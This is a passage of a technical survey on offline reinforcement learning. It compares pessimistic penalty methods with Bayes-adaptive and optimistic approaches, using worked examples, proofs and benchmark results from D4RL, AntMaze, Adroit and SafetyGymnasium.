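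The best solution is a *Bayes-adaptive policy*, which maximises average return over the plausible environments and changes its plan only when it learns something about which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this policy needs only the current state and a measure of how the probabilities of those environments have shifted since the run began.

They also prove that memoryless policies can do far worse. Imagine a corridor with cells numbered from −100 to 100. The agent starts at 0 and loses 1 for every step until it gets out. The exit is at one end, but the dataset never reaches either end, so each is equally likely. An agent with memory can walk 100 steps to the right end and, if there is no exit, 200 steps to the left end, which takes 100 or 300 steps, or 200 on average.

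An agent without a memory can't tell at cell 50 whether it is on its way to the right end or on its way back. If it always steps right from there, it may never get out. It has to choose its direction partly at random, and the proof shows that it must take at least 5,000 steps on average. Stepping left or right with equal probability takes about 30,000. In general, if each end is $n$ steps away, an agent with a memory takes $2n$ steps on average, and one without takes at least $n^2/2$. Making a memoryless policy more pessimistic would not help. An agent with a memory that plans for the worst case would also search both ends, because ignoring one of them might mean never getting out.

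### What happened at the locked doors

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. A photograph shows an aeroplane, a car, a ship or a truck, and the type of vehicle indicates which door is unlocked. The agent has 50 steps to get out. If a memoryless agent misreads the photograph, it can push at the wrong door until time runs out.

APE-V trains several Q-networks and gives them equal weights at the start of each run. After every real step, it compares each network's value estimate with the reward plus the next state's value, then shifts weight toward the networks with smaller errors. If one of two networks is off by 1 and the other is exactly right, their weights change from 50–50 to about 27–73. The policy follows the weighted average. When the agent finds a door locked, the networks that predicted an exit there lose weight, and the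 agent tries another door.

APE-V did best of the methods compared, and often got out even when only one of its five networks had read the photograph correctly. Applying the same reweighting to networks trained without it also helped, but less. The policy trained to adapt tended to try nearby doors first, even when they weren't the most likely, which saved steps.

A conservative version subtracted a multiple of the networks' standard deviation from their average value. It earned less than a single network did, and it often got stuck before trying any door. In one case, one network favoured going right and another favoured going up, so both directions had a large penalty. Both networks gave staying put a neutral value, so their disagreement about which door to try left staying put with the highest score.

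The gains were smaller elsewhere. When trained on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79 per cent of new ones and the conservative version solved 75 per cent. With 200 training mazes, APE-V solved 31 per cent and the conservative version 23 per cent. The improvement on simulated robots was minor, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to datasets that rarely leave several distinct possibilities to choose between.

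### An arm that nobody had pulled

Ni and colleagues ran an experiment much like the example with 100 pulls. The record contains only pulls of one arm, which pays out half the time. They trained an ensemble of reward models on this record, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unseen arm as about the familiar one. They then trained agents on the models' predictions with different penalty strengths and tested them on machines where the unseen arm was worse or better.

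With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulled the familiar arm, regardless of the other arm's reward. Without a penalty, the agent learned to try the unseen arm briefly and then commit to whichever was better. It got slightly less reward than the penalised agent when the unseen arm was worse, because it used some pulls to try that arm, and clearly more when the unseen arm was better. Ni and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian approach is most useful when the data are poor or contain few good actions.

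The agent got no exploration bonus. It tried the unseen arm because doing so raised its average return across the models. R-MAX, by contrast, assigns a high value to every unknown state-action pair, whether or not there is time to use what it learns.

The result depends on what the models predict for the unseen arm. The record has no data on that arm, so the spread of predictions must come from how the networks extrapolate. If every model had predicted a reward of 0.1, the agent would have had no reason to try the arm. Ghosh and colleagues anticipated this problem in an example about a driver who could take a side street. They say that an adaptive policy wouldn't beat a conservative one if the record contained no trips on side streets. The bandit example shows that an ensemble can supply a useful range of possibilities for an arm without data on it, but only if that range includes the true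 reward.

Ni and colleagues applied the approach to simulated robots by training a policy with a recurrent network, which carries a memory of the run so far. They used 100 models and kept the same one throughout each rollout, so that the agent could learn from early steps what to expect in later ones. The agent had no penalty to protect it against inflated values, so it relied on long rollouts instead. The value estimate at the end of a rollout counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in that estimate keeps 95 per cent of its size after five steps and less than 1 per cent after 500.

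Model errors can also accumulate over long rollouts, so the algorithm stops each one when ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold, preferably the highest disagreement found in the recorded data. The agent therefore gets little simulated practice beyond that threshold, but the algorithm does not penalize unfamiliar states. Across standard benchmarks, it performed about as well as leading conservative methods.

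### When training resumes

A Bayes-adaptive policy adapts through its memory while its network stays the same. In *offline-to-online* learning, engineers train an agent on a fixed dataset and then continue training it on new experience. If the agent remains pessimistic, however, it may mostly collect data similar to what it already has.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this problem in bandits, comparing the pessimistic and optimistic rules that Xiao and colleagues studied. The pessimistic rule (LCB) picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, and the optimistic rule (UCB) picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. With $K$ arms and $n$ results for an arm, these bounds lie $\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/(2n)}$ below and above the arm's average result, where $\delta$ sets the confidence level.

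Suppose arm A has 100 results averaging 0.5, arm B has four results averaging 0.5, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The interval is about 0.36 to 0.64 for A and −0.18 to 1.18 for B. LCB picks A because its interval has the higher lower end. After 300 more pulls with the same average, A's lower end has risen to 0.43 while B's is still −0.18, so LCB favors A even more strongly. If B's true average is 0.9, LCB may never find out. UCB picks B because its interval has the higher upper end. If B's true average is 0.2, about 11 more typical results bring its upper end below A's, and UCB switches to A after losing roughly 3 in total reward.

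UCB isn't always better. A UCB agent with only one pull will use it on the least familiar arm and never benefit from what it learns. Sentenac and colleagues measure regret against both the best arm and the policy that produced the data, and find that neither rule is better on both measures for every number of rounds. Their algorithm starts close to LCB and moves towards UCB over the rounds, and it performs nearly as well as the better of the two at any point. Their proofs cover only bandits, but they expect the idea to extend further.

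### Low values can make an agent forget

Pessimistic training can also cause the opposite problem, in which the agent abandons a good familiar policy for a worse new one. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a conservative Q-learning agent that was trained further on a simulated task of picking up an object. The agent's success rate dropped soon after the new training began. As it recovered over many steps, its Q-values rose towards their true scale.

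Suppose the agent's usual action is really worth 10, but the conservative penalty has lowered that action's estimated value to 2. The agent then tries another action, really worth 5, and the new experience raises its estimate to nearly 5. The policy switches to this worse action until further updates raise the first action's estimate.

Nakamoto and colleagues prevent much of this with a floor under the estimates. A Q-function is *calibrated* if the learned policy's average estimated value in each recorded state is at least the true value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy:

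$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\ \ge\ V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy, $\mu$ is the reference policy and $V^\mu(s)$ is its value at $s$, which Cal-QL can estimate from the rewards that followed $s$ in the dataset. Cal-QL changes one line of conservative Q-learning, replacing $Q(s,a)$ with the larger of $Q(s,a)$ and $V^\mu(s)$ in the term that pushes values down. Once $Q(s,a)$ falls below $V^\mu(s)$, the downward push stops.

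If the reference policy is worth 6, the estimate for the usual action, which is worth 10, stays at about 6, so the action worth 5 no longer looks better. An action worth 8 could still displace the usual one for a while, so the protection depends on how good the reference policy is. In 2023, Cal-QL beat the best existing methods on 9 of 11 tasks. It makes the low estimates less misleading once new data arrive, but it doesn't reward exploration.

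### Moving from pessimism to optimism

With a learned model, the penalty can shrink even when the agent has no incentive to reduce it. *MOORe* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept MOPO's penalty during online training and gave recorded data less weight as training went on. As the models were retrained on new experience, their uncertainty fell quickly, and the algorithm ended up behaving like an ordinary online one. But at each update, the policy maximised reward minus the current penalty and got no credit for steps that would lower the penalty later, so any investigation was a side effect of ordinary training.

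Removing the penalty doesn't always remove the low values. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines methods without an explicit penalty and finds that their Q-values still stay low when online training begins. The paper assumes this happens because the record contains many poor runs, and Bellman updates spread their low returns to other states and actions. This would be a different kind of pessimism, because plentiful data on bad behaviour can produce it without any uncertainty. The paper proposes training only the policy on the record and starting a new Q-function online. The new Q-function's estimates rose faster and had smaller errors than those of a Q-function carried over from offline training.

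How much pessimism to carry over may also depend on the online task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on the same recorded data with different balances between predicted reward and model uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the recorded one, and the most optimistic did best when the task's rewards and dynamics had changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings. The optimistic policies give priority to the model's predicted reward, but they don't add R-MAX's bonus for unfamiliar states.

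The method therefore postpones the choice of balance until online training. It first trains a pool of policies with different balances, then uses a bandit algorithm to pick one at each step, depending on the current state. The bandit algorithm adds a bonus to policies that it has seldom tried in similar states, and the bonus shrinks as it tries them. This bonus rewards the bandit algorithm for investigating, although the pessimistic policies in the pool still get no reward for it.

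## What does avoiding the unfamiliar cost in performance?

An agent that avoids unfamiliar options misses both the rewards and the losses they would have brought. On 33 datasets, Ni and colleagues compared leading pessimistic methods with NEUBAY, their agent that trains without a pessimism penalty and can adapt during a run. The best pessimistic method had a higher average score than NEUBAY on every benchmark, sometimes only slightly. However, adding a strong penalty to NEUBAY usually lowered its scores, most of all when the recorded behaviour was poor.

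### Scores on the standard benchmarks

Researchers usually report a *normalised score*, which puts different tasks on one scale:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return}-\text{random policy's return}}$$

If a random policy earns 200 and the expert earns 3,200, a policy that earns 2,600 gets a score of 80. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference experts aren't perfect.

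The most widely used datasets come from the D4RL collection, whose 12 locomotion datasets cover three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and four kinds of data. "Random" data come from a policy that acts at random, and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything an agent experienced while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert runs. NeoRL uses the same robots, but its policies vary their actions less, so its datasets cover fewer situations.

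The other two benchmarks are harder. In Adroit, a simulated robot arm with 28 degrees of freedom manipulates a pen, a door or a hammer, and some datasets hold only 5,000 to 10,000 steps of human demonstration. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze, so the score is roughly the percentage of runs that succeed.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
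|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 (ReBRAC) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

VIPO trains its model to predict next states and to give consistent value estimates. LEQ estimates values with a low expectile, and ReBRAC learns without a model. On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY beat two older pessimistic methods, conservative Q-learning (which averaged 61.6) and MOPO (70.3), but trailed the best recent ones.

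The whole gap between NEUBAY and VIPO on D4RL locomotion comes from Hopper's medium dataset, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and VIPO 107.7. Over the other 11 datasets, NEUBAY averaged about 82.5 and VIPO about 81.4. In AntMaze, more than half of the gap between NEUBAY and LEQ comes from the two largest mazes, where NEUBAY scored close to zero and LEQ about 60.

Differences of a few points mean little here. Ni and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from earlier publications, and on D4RL locomotion some of those methods trained for one million updates and others for three million, while NEUBAY trained for two million. Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. MOBILE, a pessimistic method, averaged 0.0 on AntMaze in one set of published results and 28.9 in another with different tuning. NEUBAY's results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 around its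 average of 106.4 on Walker2d's medium data. NEUBAY set the highest average yet on 7 of the 33 datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on 3.

### Adding a penalty to the same agent

Ni and colleagues isolated the effect of a penalty by adding one to NEUBAY and changing nothing else, since whole algorithms also differ in their networks, rollout lengths and training. At each simulated step, they subtracted from the reward a weight $\lambda$ times the ensemble's disagreement, divided by the average disagreement on recorded steps. A weight of 1 therefore takes 1 unit of reward from a step with average disagreement.

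The rows for the four kinds of D4RL data average results over the three robots. The AntMaze row leaves out the two largest mazes.

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, all 12 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Random data | 31.9 | 38.9 | 35.7 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Medium-replay data | 94.0 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 51.2 |
| Medium data | 79.7 | 75.4 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 67.1 |
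| Medium-expert data | 114.9 | 114.5 | 114.1 | 110.0 | 104.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| AntMaze, four mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The overall average hardly changes up to a weight of 0.2 because large gains and losses cancel out. At 0.2, the score on Hopper's medium data rises from 54.2 to 105.8, while the score on Walker2d's medium data falls from 106.4 to 77.9. The average over the 11 datasets other than Hopper's medium data drops from 82.5 to 78.1.

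The best weight also differs between datasets. Hopper did best with 0.04 on random data and 0.2 on medium data, and the robot arm did best with 1 on human demonstrations of the pen task. Choosing the best of the five weights for each D4RL locomotion dataset would give an average of 86.8, higher than VIPO's. That figure is too optimistic because the highest of five noisy results tends to be an overestimate, as with the ten actions that were all worth 0.

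In this experiment, Ni and colleagues kept the other settings that worked best without a penalty, so the penalised versions might have done better with their own tuning. All versions kept NEUBAY's cut-off on rollouts, so even the agent without a penalty got little practice in very unfamiliar situations. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of penalising moderately unfamiliar steps when a cut-off already limits very unfamiliar ones.

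Ni and colleagues also tested NEUBAY without its memory, so the agent had no penalty but couldn't adapt during a run. Its average fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. In the four mazes it fell from 43.2 to 1.3. Investigating during a run apparently adds little in the locomotion tasks, perhaps because the robot has little left to find out. The locomotion scores are therefore better evidence of how much performance an agent loses by avoiding unfamiliar actions than of how much it loses by failing to investigate.

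### Poor records and narrow records

Ni and colleagues grouped the 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

The penalty results suggest why data quality matters. Medium-expert data contain many good runs, so a penalised agent can do well by staying close to them. Even a penalty weight of 5 lowers its score by only about 10 points. Random data contain few good sequences of actions, so a good policy has to combine steps in ways the data seldom show, which the penalty discourages. With a weight of 5, the Walker2d agent scored 0.0 on random data, the same as acting at random. This agrees with Ni and colleagues' two-armed bandit, where a heavily penalised agent never tried the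 better arm.

When the dataset is narrow, too little pessimism can hurt performance. The models are trained on few variations of the recorded behaviour, so their range of predictions may not include the true outcome. Ni and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for NEUBAY's weak results. On human demonstrations of the pen task, NEUBAY scored 20.8 and the best penalty raised this to 35.9, but plain behaviour cloning scored 71.0. Copying the demonstrations worked better than either approach because they were good and the dataset was small.

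However, a penalty does not always help when data are narrow. The AntMaze data have narrow coverage because they come from a planner that sent the robot along a few collision-free routes. On these data, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

Poor data also don't put every pessimistic method at a disadvantage. On the three random datasets, conservative Q-learning averaged 14.0, while VIPO averaged 32.0 and NEUBAY 31.9. On NeoRL's three low-quality datasets, VIPO averaged 52.3 and NEUBAY 42.4. The evidence that pessimism hurts performance on poor data is strong for heavy penalties and conservative Q-learning, but weak for the best current methods.

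Conservative Q-learning has particular trouble with mixed data, because its penalty depends on an action's share of the dataset. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) mixed random and expert runs of HalfCheetah and Walker2d into datasets of a million steps each. Conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share rose from 50 to 90 per cent.

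Suppose the expert always takes the same action in some state and the random policy almost never does. A policy that always takes the expert's action is then penalised for departing from the dataset. The penalty is $\alpha$ when half the data comes from the expert and $9\alpha$ when a tenth does, even though the dataset still contains 100,000 expert steps in the second case. The experiment doesn't prove that the penalty caused the decline, because the amount of expert data also fell by four-fifths and there was no unpenalised learner for comparison.

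Zhang and colleagues proposed grouping similar steps, training more often on the rare groups, and waiving the penalty up to a tolerance. With a tolerance of 2, the penalty of $\alpha$ disappears and the penalty of $9\alpha$ falls to $7\alpha$. They reported better results than earlier methods on their mixed datasets. The method is still pessimistic, but it lets a policy depart further from the majority behaviour before it penalizes the policy.

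### Settings chosen by looking at the answer

Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset, the learning rate of the agent's memory and the share of real steps in its training data. They ran finished policies in the real environment and kept the best settings. On D4RL locomotion, they tried up to 15 combinations per dataset, and the best share of real steps ranged from 5 to 80 per cent.

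Most published offline methods, including those in the comparison, follow the same practice, but an engineer with only a fixed dataset can't. The published scores therefore show what a method can achieve with good settings, and may be well above what someone would get by guessing them.

This matters especially for the penalty weight. On Hopper's medium data, a weight of 0.2 nearly doubled the score, while 0.04 left it at 52.2 and 5 gave 64.8. The right value can't be read from the recorded data. Ni and colleagues suggest testing settings on the learned models instead, but this depends on the models being accurate for the policies being tested.

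In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) try to avoid both excessive pessimism and separate tuning for each dataset. Guo and colleagues used only the $k$-th lowest of several predictions, but this method averages the $k$ lowest. Each gets a weight proportional to $e^{-q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is the predicted value. If three models predict 2, 6 and 10, with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 4$, the two lowest predictions get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The result is about 3.1, between the worst case of 2 and the plain average of 6. Increasing $k$ can only raise the value. They report state-of-the-art results in their own experiments, using the same settings on every dataset.

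### How well estimated uncertainty tracks real error

A penalty reduces performance least when it falls on steps that the model predicts badly. Ni and colleagues checked whether it does by replaying recorded action sequences in their models and comparing the predicted states with the recorded ones. For 18 combinations of training and test data, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error. The correlation is 1 if steps with more disagreement always have larger errors and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

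The correlation was 0.80 for models trained and tested on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, but it was below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 combinations. Disagreement is therefore a useful guide to error, but it doesn't reliably rank individual steps. These figures may overstate the relationship because, like the ANYmal D results, they pool steps from different points in a rollout.

Ni and colleagues argue that a poor ranking harms a cut-off less than a penalty. A cut-off works as long as the severe errors lie beyond it, whereas a penalty changes the reward at every step and so also discourages accurate steps that the ensemble ranks as uncertain. They found that the highest disagreement in the record reliably separated out the severe errors, provided that the models used layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals at a stable scale. Without it, the worst prediction errors grew explosively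 in 16 of the 18 combinations.

### Short rollouts create a problem of their own

Better error estimates would not settle how much avoidance is necessary, because some of the overestimation that penalties suppress doesn't come from model error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the environment's true dynamics. With no model error, the penalties should have been unnecessary, but all the methods that rely on penalising model error failed completely on most environments.

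The cause is how short rollouts train the values. Suppose the dataset covers cells 1 to 4 of a long corridor, and every rollout starts in one of those cells and lasts two steps. A rollout that moves right twice from cell 4 ends in cell 6. The update for cell 5 uses the network's value for cell 6, but no rollout takes a step from cell 6, so no update corrects that value. If that value is 2 and the true value is 0, Bellman updates carry the error back to cells 5 and 4, and the policy learns to go to cell 6, even though the simulator is perfect.

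Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*. These states resemble the corridor's side door, whose value also stayed wrong because no update started from it. Here, however, the states that updates start from depend on the length of the rollouts as well as on the recorded data.

Ni and colleagues extended the analysis to agents with a memory. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the error in the value of the first step is at most

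$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j+\gamma^H\varepsilon$$

where $\delta_j$ bounds the error that a single update leaves behind and $\varepsilon$ is the error at the final state. The last term shrinks as rollouts get longer, and many of NEUBAY's lasted 64 steps or more, against one or five for MOPO.

Their experiments with the cut-off support this explanation. As they lowered it from the highest disagreement in the record to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles, the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5. At the lowest setting, rollouts lasted roughly 1 to 10 steps, and the agent scored 5 or less on 16 datasets across the benchmarks. If model error were the only problem, a lower cut-off should have improved results, because it keeps the agent to steps on which the models agree. Scores fell instead, and the learned values rose far above the policies' actual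 returns.

A penalty that grows with distance from the recorded data probably hides this problem, because edge-of-reach states tend to be furthest from the recorded starting points. Some of the benefit MOPO gets from its penalty may therefore come from correcting a side effect of its short rollouts. This would help explain why, in the MOPO experiments, a penalty equal to the model's true error did no better than a rough estimate of that error.

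Sims and colleagues' own remedy is pessimistic, so the finding is not an argument against pessimism in general. The remedy lowers values where several Q-functions disagree, which catches states that no update has trained. MOReL avoids much of the problem by giving unknown steps a fixed bad outcome instead of relying on the network's guess, and its rollouts can last up to 500 steps. Ni and colleagues describe a 2026 method, ADM-v2, that simulates whole runs of up to 1,000 steps and does well with an uncertainty penalty. In its tests, very long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could hurt when it was weak, because errors then accumulated unchecked.

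## Does a pessimistic agent stay put?

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the reward it maximises and the pessimism that keeps it near its data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues separated the two by changing the rewards in standard datasets. They tried setting every reward to zero, replacing rewards with random numbers between 0 and 1, and reversing the sign of the true rewards.

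One dataset holds medium-quality runs of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its true reward is 1 per step for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. With the reward reversed, falling over at once is better than hopping forward. Yet agents trained on the reversed reward stayed upright for 998 steps on average and scored 91.5. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 808 steps and scored 84.8, while the recorded runs averaged 457 steps and a score of 44.3.

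These agents used ATAC, which trains a policy against a second network, the critic. The critic is trained to assign values that roughly fit the data but rate the policy as poorly as possible compared with the recorded actions. This pessimism leads offline agents to choose policies that stay within the data support over the long run, a tendency Li and colleagues call the *survival instinct*.

### A constraint that nobody wrote down

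Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if a state-action pair is outside the data support and 0 if it is inside. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\ V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_c\le 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and $V^\pi_f$ is the expected discounted sum of $f$ along the policy's path from the usual starting states. Since $c$ is never negative, a policy meets the constraint only if it never takes an unrecorded step.

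The constraint arises because a pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward function that agrees with the data, including those that give very low rewards elsewhere. Suppose all the recorded rewards are zero, and the learned policy's return is guaranteed to be at most $E$ below that of any policy that stays in the support, even if every unrecorded step has reward $-R$. In that case, a policy that stays in the support earns 0 and the learned policy earns $-RN$, where $N$ is its expected discounted number of unrecorded steps. So $N\le E/R$.

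If the recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1, leaving the data could also bring a gain of up to $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 at a discount factor of 0.99. The bound becomes $(200+E)/R$, so when $R$ is 20,000 the agent takes at most $0.01 + E/R$ unrecorded steps. The error $E$ can itself grow with $R$, but it shrinks towards zero as the amount of data increases.

Li and colleagues show that nine algorithms have this property when the values are stored in a table, including ATAC, MOReL and a version of MOPO. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning are not among the nine. MOPO qualifies only if its penalty outside the data is about as large as the highest possible value of a state. The penalty weights of 1 and 5 in MOPO's experiments gave much weaker penalties, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the half-cheetah that apparently left its data to jump. The theorem also requires that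 some policy can stay in the support, and the proof doesn't account for the difficulty of finding such a policy with a neural network.

### Why copying leads to the lava

An agent that takes a recorded action whenever one is available can still reach states the data doesn't cover. Li and colleagues show this in a five-by-five grid where the agent can step forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is 1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. A run lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there. Of the 500 recordings, 100 are identical and follow the best route to the key. The other 400 are also identical and end when the agent enters the lava.

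Behaviour cloning takes the most common recorded action in each state, so it walks into the lava and earns −1.19. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and earns 0.92, the highest possible return. It does so with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

Nobody recorded an action after the lava, so the algorithm gives that state a floor value, set below any return the agent could get. The recordings that reach the key continue to the end of the run, so the floor never applies to them. With zero rewards and no count-based penalty, the floor is −1, so the lava route is worth −1 and the key route is worth 0. Bellman updates carry this difference back to where the routes separate. Under the reversed reward, touching the lava earns 1, so the floor has to be low enough to outweigh that reward.

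The lava route has four times as much data, so a penalty based only on counts would slightly favour it, but the agent avoids it because the data along it run out. Hopper's recordings also run out. Li, Misra and colleagues explain on the *Survival Instinct in Offline RL* project page that a recording ends when the robot is about to fall, so the data can be safe even though the policy that produced them was not.

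### Sixteen thousand agents

For the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and the decision transformer. PSPI resembles ATAC, but its critic lowers its estimate of the policy's value instead of the policy's advantage over the recorded actions. The decision transformer predicts the next action from earlier steps and a target return, and has no explicit pessimism. The agents were trained on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

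These are ATAC's average scores over ten training runs on some of the D4RL datasets:

| Dataset | Recorded runs | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
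| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium data for Hopper and Walker2d, the reward had little or only moderate effect on scores. These robots can fall, so their longer recordings tend to be better. Wrong rewards lowered scores much more on the medium-replay data, which contain many different ways to stay upright, though ATAC still scored far above behaviour cloning there.

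HalfCheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, so surviving doesn't separate good behaviour from bad. With wrong rewards, ATAC did about as well as behaviour cloning on the medium data and much worse on the medium-expert data, which mix runs of very different quality. The expert data are an exception because they come from a nearly optimal policy, so an agent can stay within them only by behaving like the expert.

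On Walker2d's medium data, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and the full data, but only 1.2 to 14.5 in the tests with wrong rewards. The wrong rewards were probably not the main cause of the drop. For these tests, Li and colleagues had also deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data, since a recorded fall would count as familiar. With the falls deleted, conservative Q-learning scored 2.1 even with the true reward, and its robot fell after about 130 steps. ATAC's score with the true reward barely changed when the falls were deleted, from 86.8 to 86.4.

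Li and colleagues suggest that the missing endings made training unstable. Another possible cause is that conservative Q-learning penalises actions only at states from which the record continues, so actions at the last state before each fall go unpenalised. Either way, a conservative Q-learning agent does not reliably stay within its data.

Deleting the falls also partly explains a more surprising result: on Hopper's random data, ATAC scored higher with a reward of zero (22.6) than with the true reward (5.6). With the true reward and the falls deleted, it scored 18.8, so most of that gain came from the deletion.

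The team tuned each algorithm's pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, by running trial policies and measuring their true score. Someone who had only the wrong reward could not do this. The chosen settings still fit the theory. ATAC's critic has a weight on fitting the data, and lowering it makes the algorithm more pessimistic. On eight of the ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the best weight was lower for the reversed reward than for the zero reward, and on the other two it was equal. A more misleading reward seems to need more pessimism to override it.

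Shin, Dragan and Brown had independently found that another offline algorithm learned well from zero or random rewards on D4RL's locomotion data, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues did not test model-based algorithms or tasks with camera images.

### When staying in the data is good behaviour

The property that makes wrong rewards harmless is called *positive data bias*. Data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a set of rewards if, whichever of those rewards the data contain, every policy that solves the constrained problem earns a true return within $\epsilon$ of the best. The bias is infinite if all such policies are optimal. If the data cover the best policy, a pessimistic agent can therefore do well when either the reward is correct or the data have a strong positive bias.

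Data from good operators doesn't guarantee this bias. Suppose an expert nearly always drives the corridor robot to the charger but opens the closet door once in a thousand runs. Behaviour cloning would still do well, but opening the door is within the support of the data. If all rewards were zero, the support constraint would give an agent no reason to prefer the charger to the closet.

Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training on the three wrong rewards and using the worst true return that results:

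$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\}}$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give estimates of about 11.8 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for Walker2d's medium-replay data. An estimate of 1 means that at least one wrong reward reduced the score to zero.

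The estimate reflects the algorithm as much as the data. For Walker2d's medium data, it is 3.7 with ATAC and about 1.0 with conservative Q-learning. It also doesn't account for how well behaviour cloning would do. The estimate is 1.7 for both HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and Walker2d's medium-replay data, although ATAC's worst score was well below behaviour cloning's on the HalfCheetah data and more than twice behaviour cloning's on the Walker2d data.

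Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control experiment, because a high benchmark score may depend little on the reward. This weak dependence may explain why a moderate penalty helped NEUBAY so much on Hopper's medium data, where ATAC scored 94.0 when trained without any reward.

Li and colleagues warn that the bias toward staying in the data may also conflict with what the user wants, and that an agent may then behave badly even with the correct reward. Suppose engineers switch off the recorder whenever the corridor robot reaches its charger but don't mark the charger as the end of the task. The data then don't show what happens after the charger, just as they don't show what happens after the lava. With a low enough floor value, a pessimistic robot would step back and forth between recorded cells forever, even with a reward of 1 for reaching the charger. Social prejudices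 in a dataset raise a similar problem, because relabelling the rewards may not remove their effect on the policy.

More varied data would make the agent less sensitive to such accidents but more dependent on a good reward. This qualifies the common advice to collect the most exploratory data possible.

### Deleting the unsafe steps

If a dataset contains only safe states, an agent that stays within those states should be safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated navigation and pushing tasks that mark unsafe steps. They deleted every step marked unsafe, then ran the ATAC and PSPI algorithms unchanged.

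ATAC kept its total cost within the limit on 9 of the 16 datasets, and PSPI on 6. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which was given the full data and the limit, did so on 7. ATAC did well for such a simple method, but it is far from guaranteed to stay within the limit. On the four circling tasks, its cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit, compared with 0.7 to 2.5 times for the specialised algorithms.

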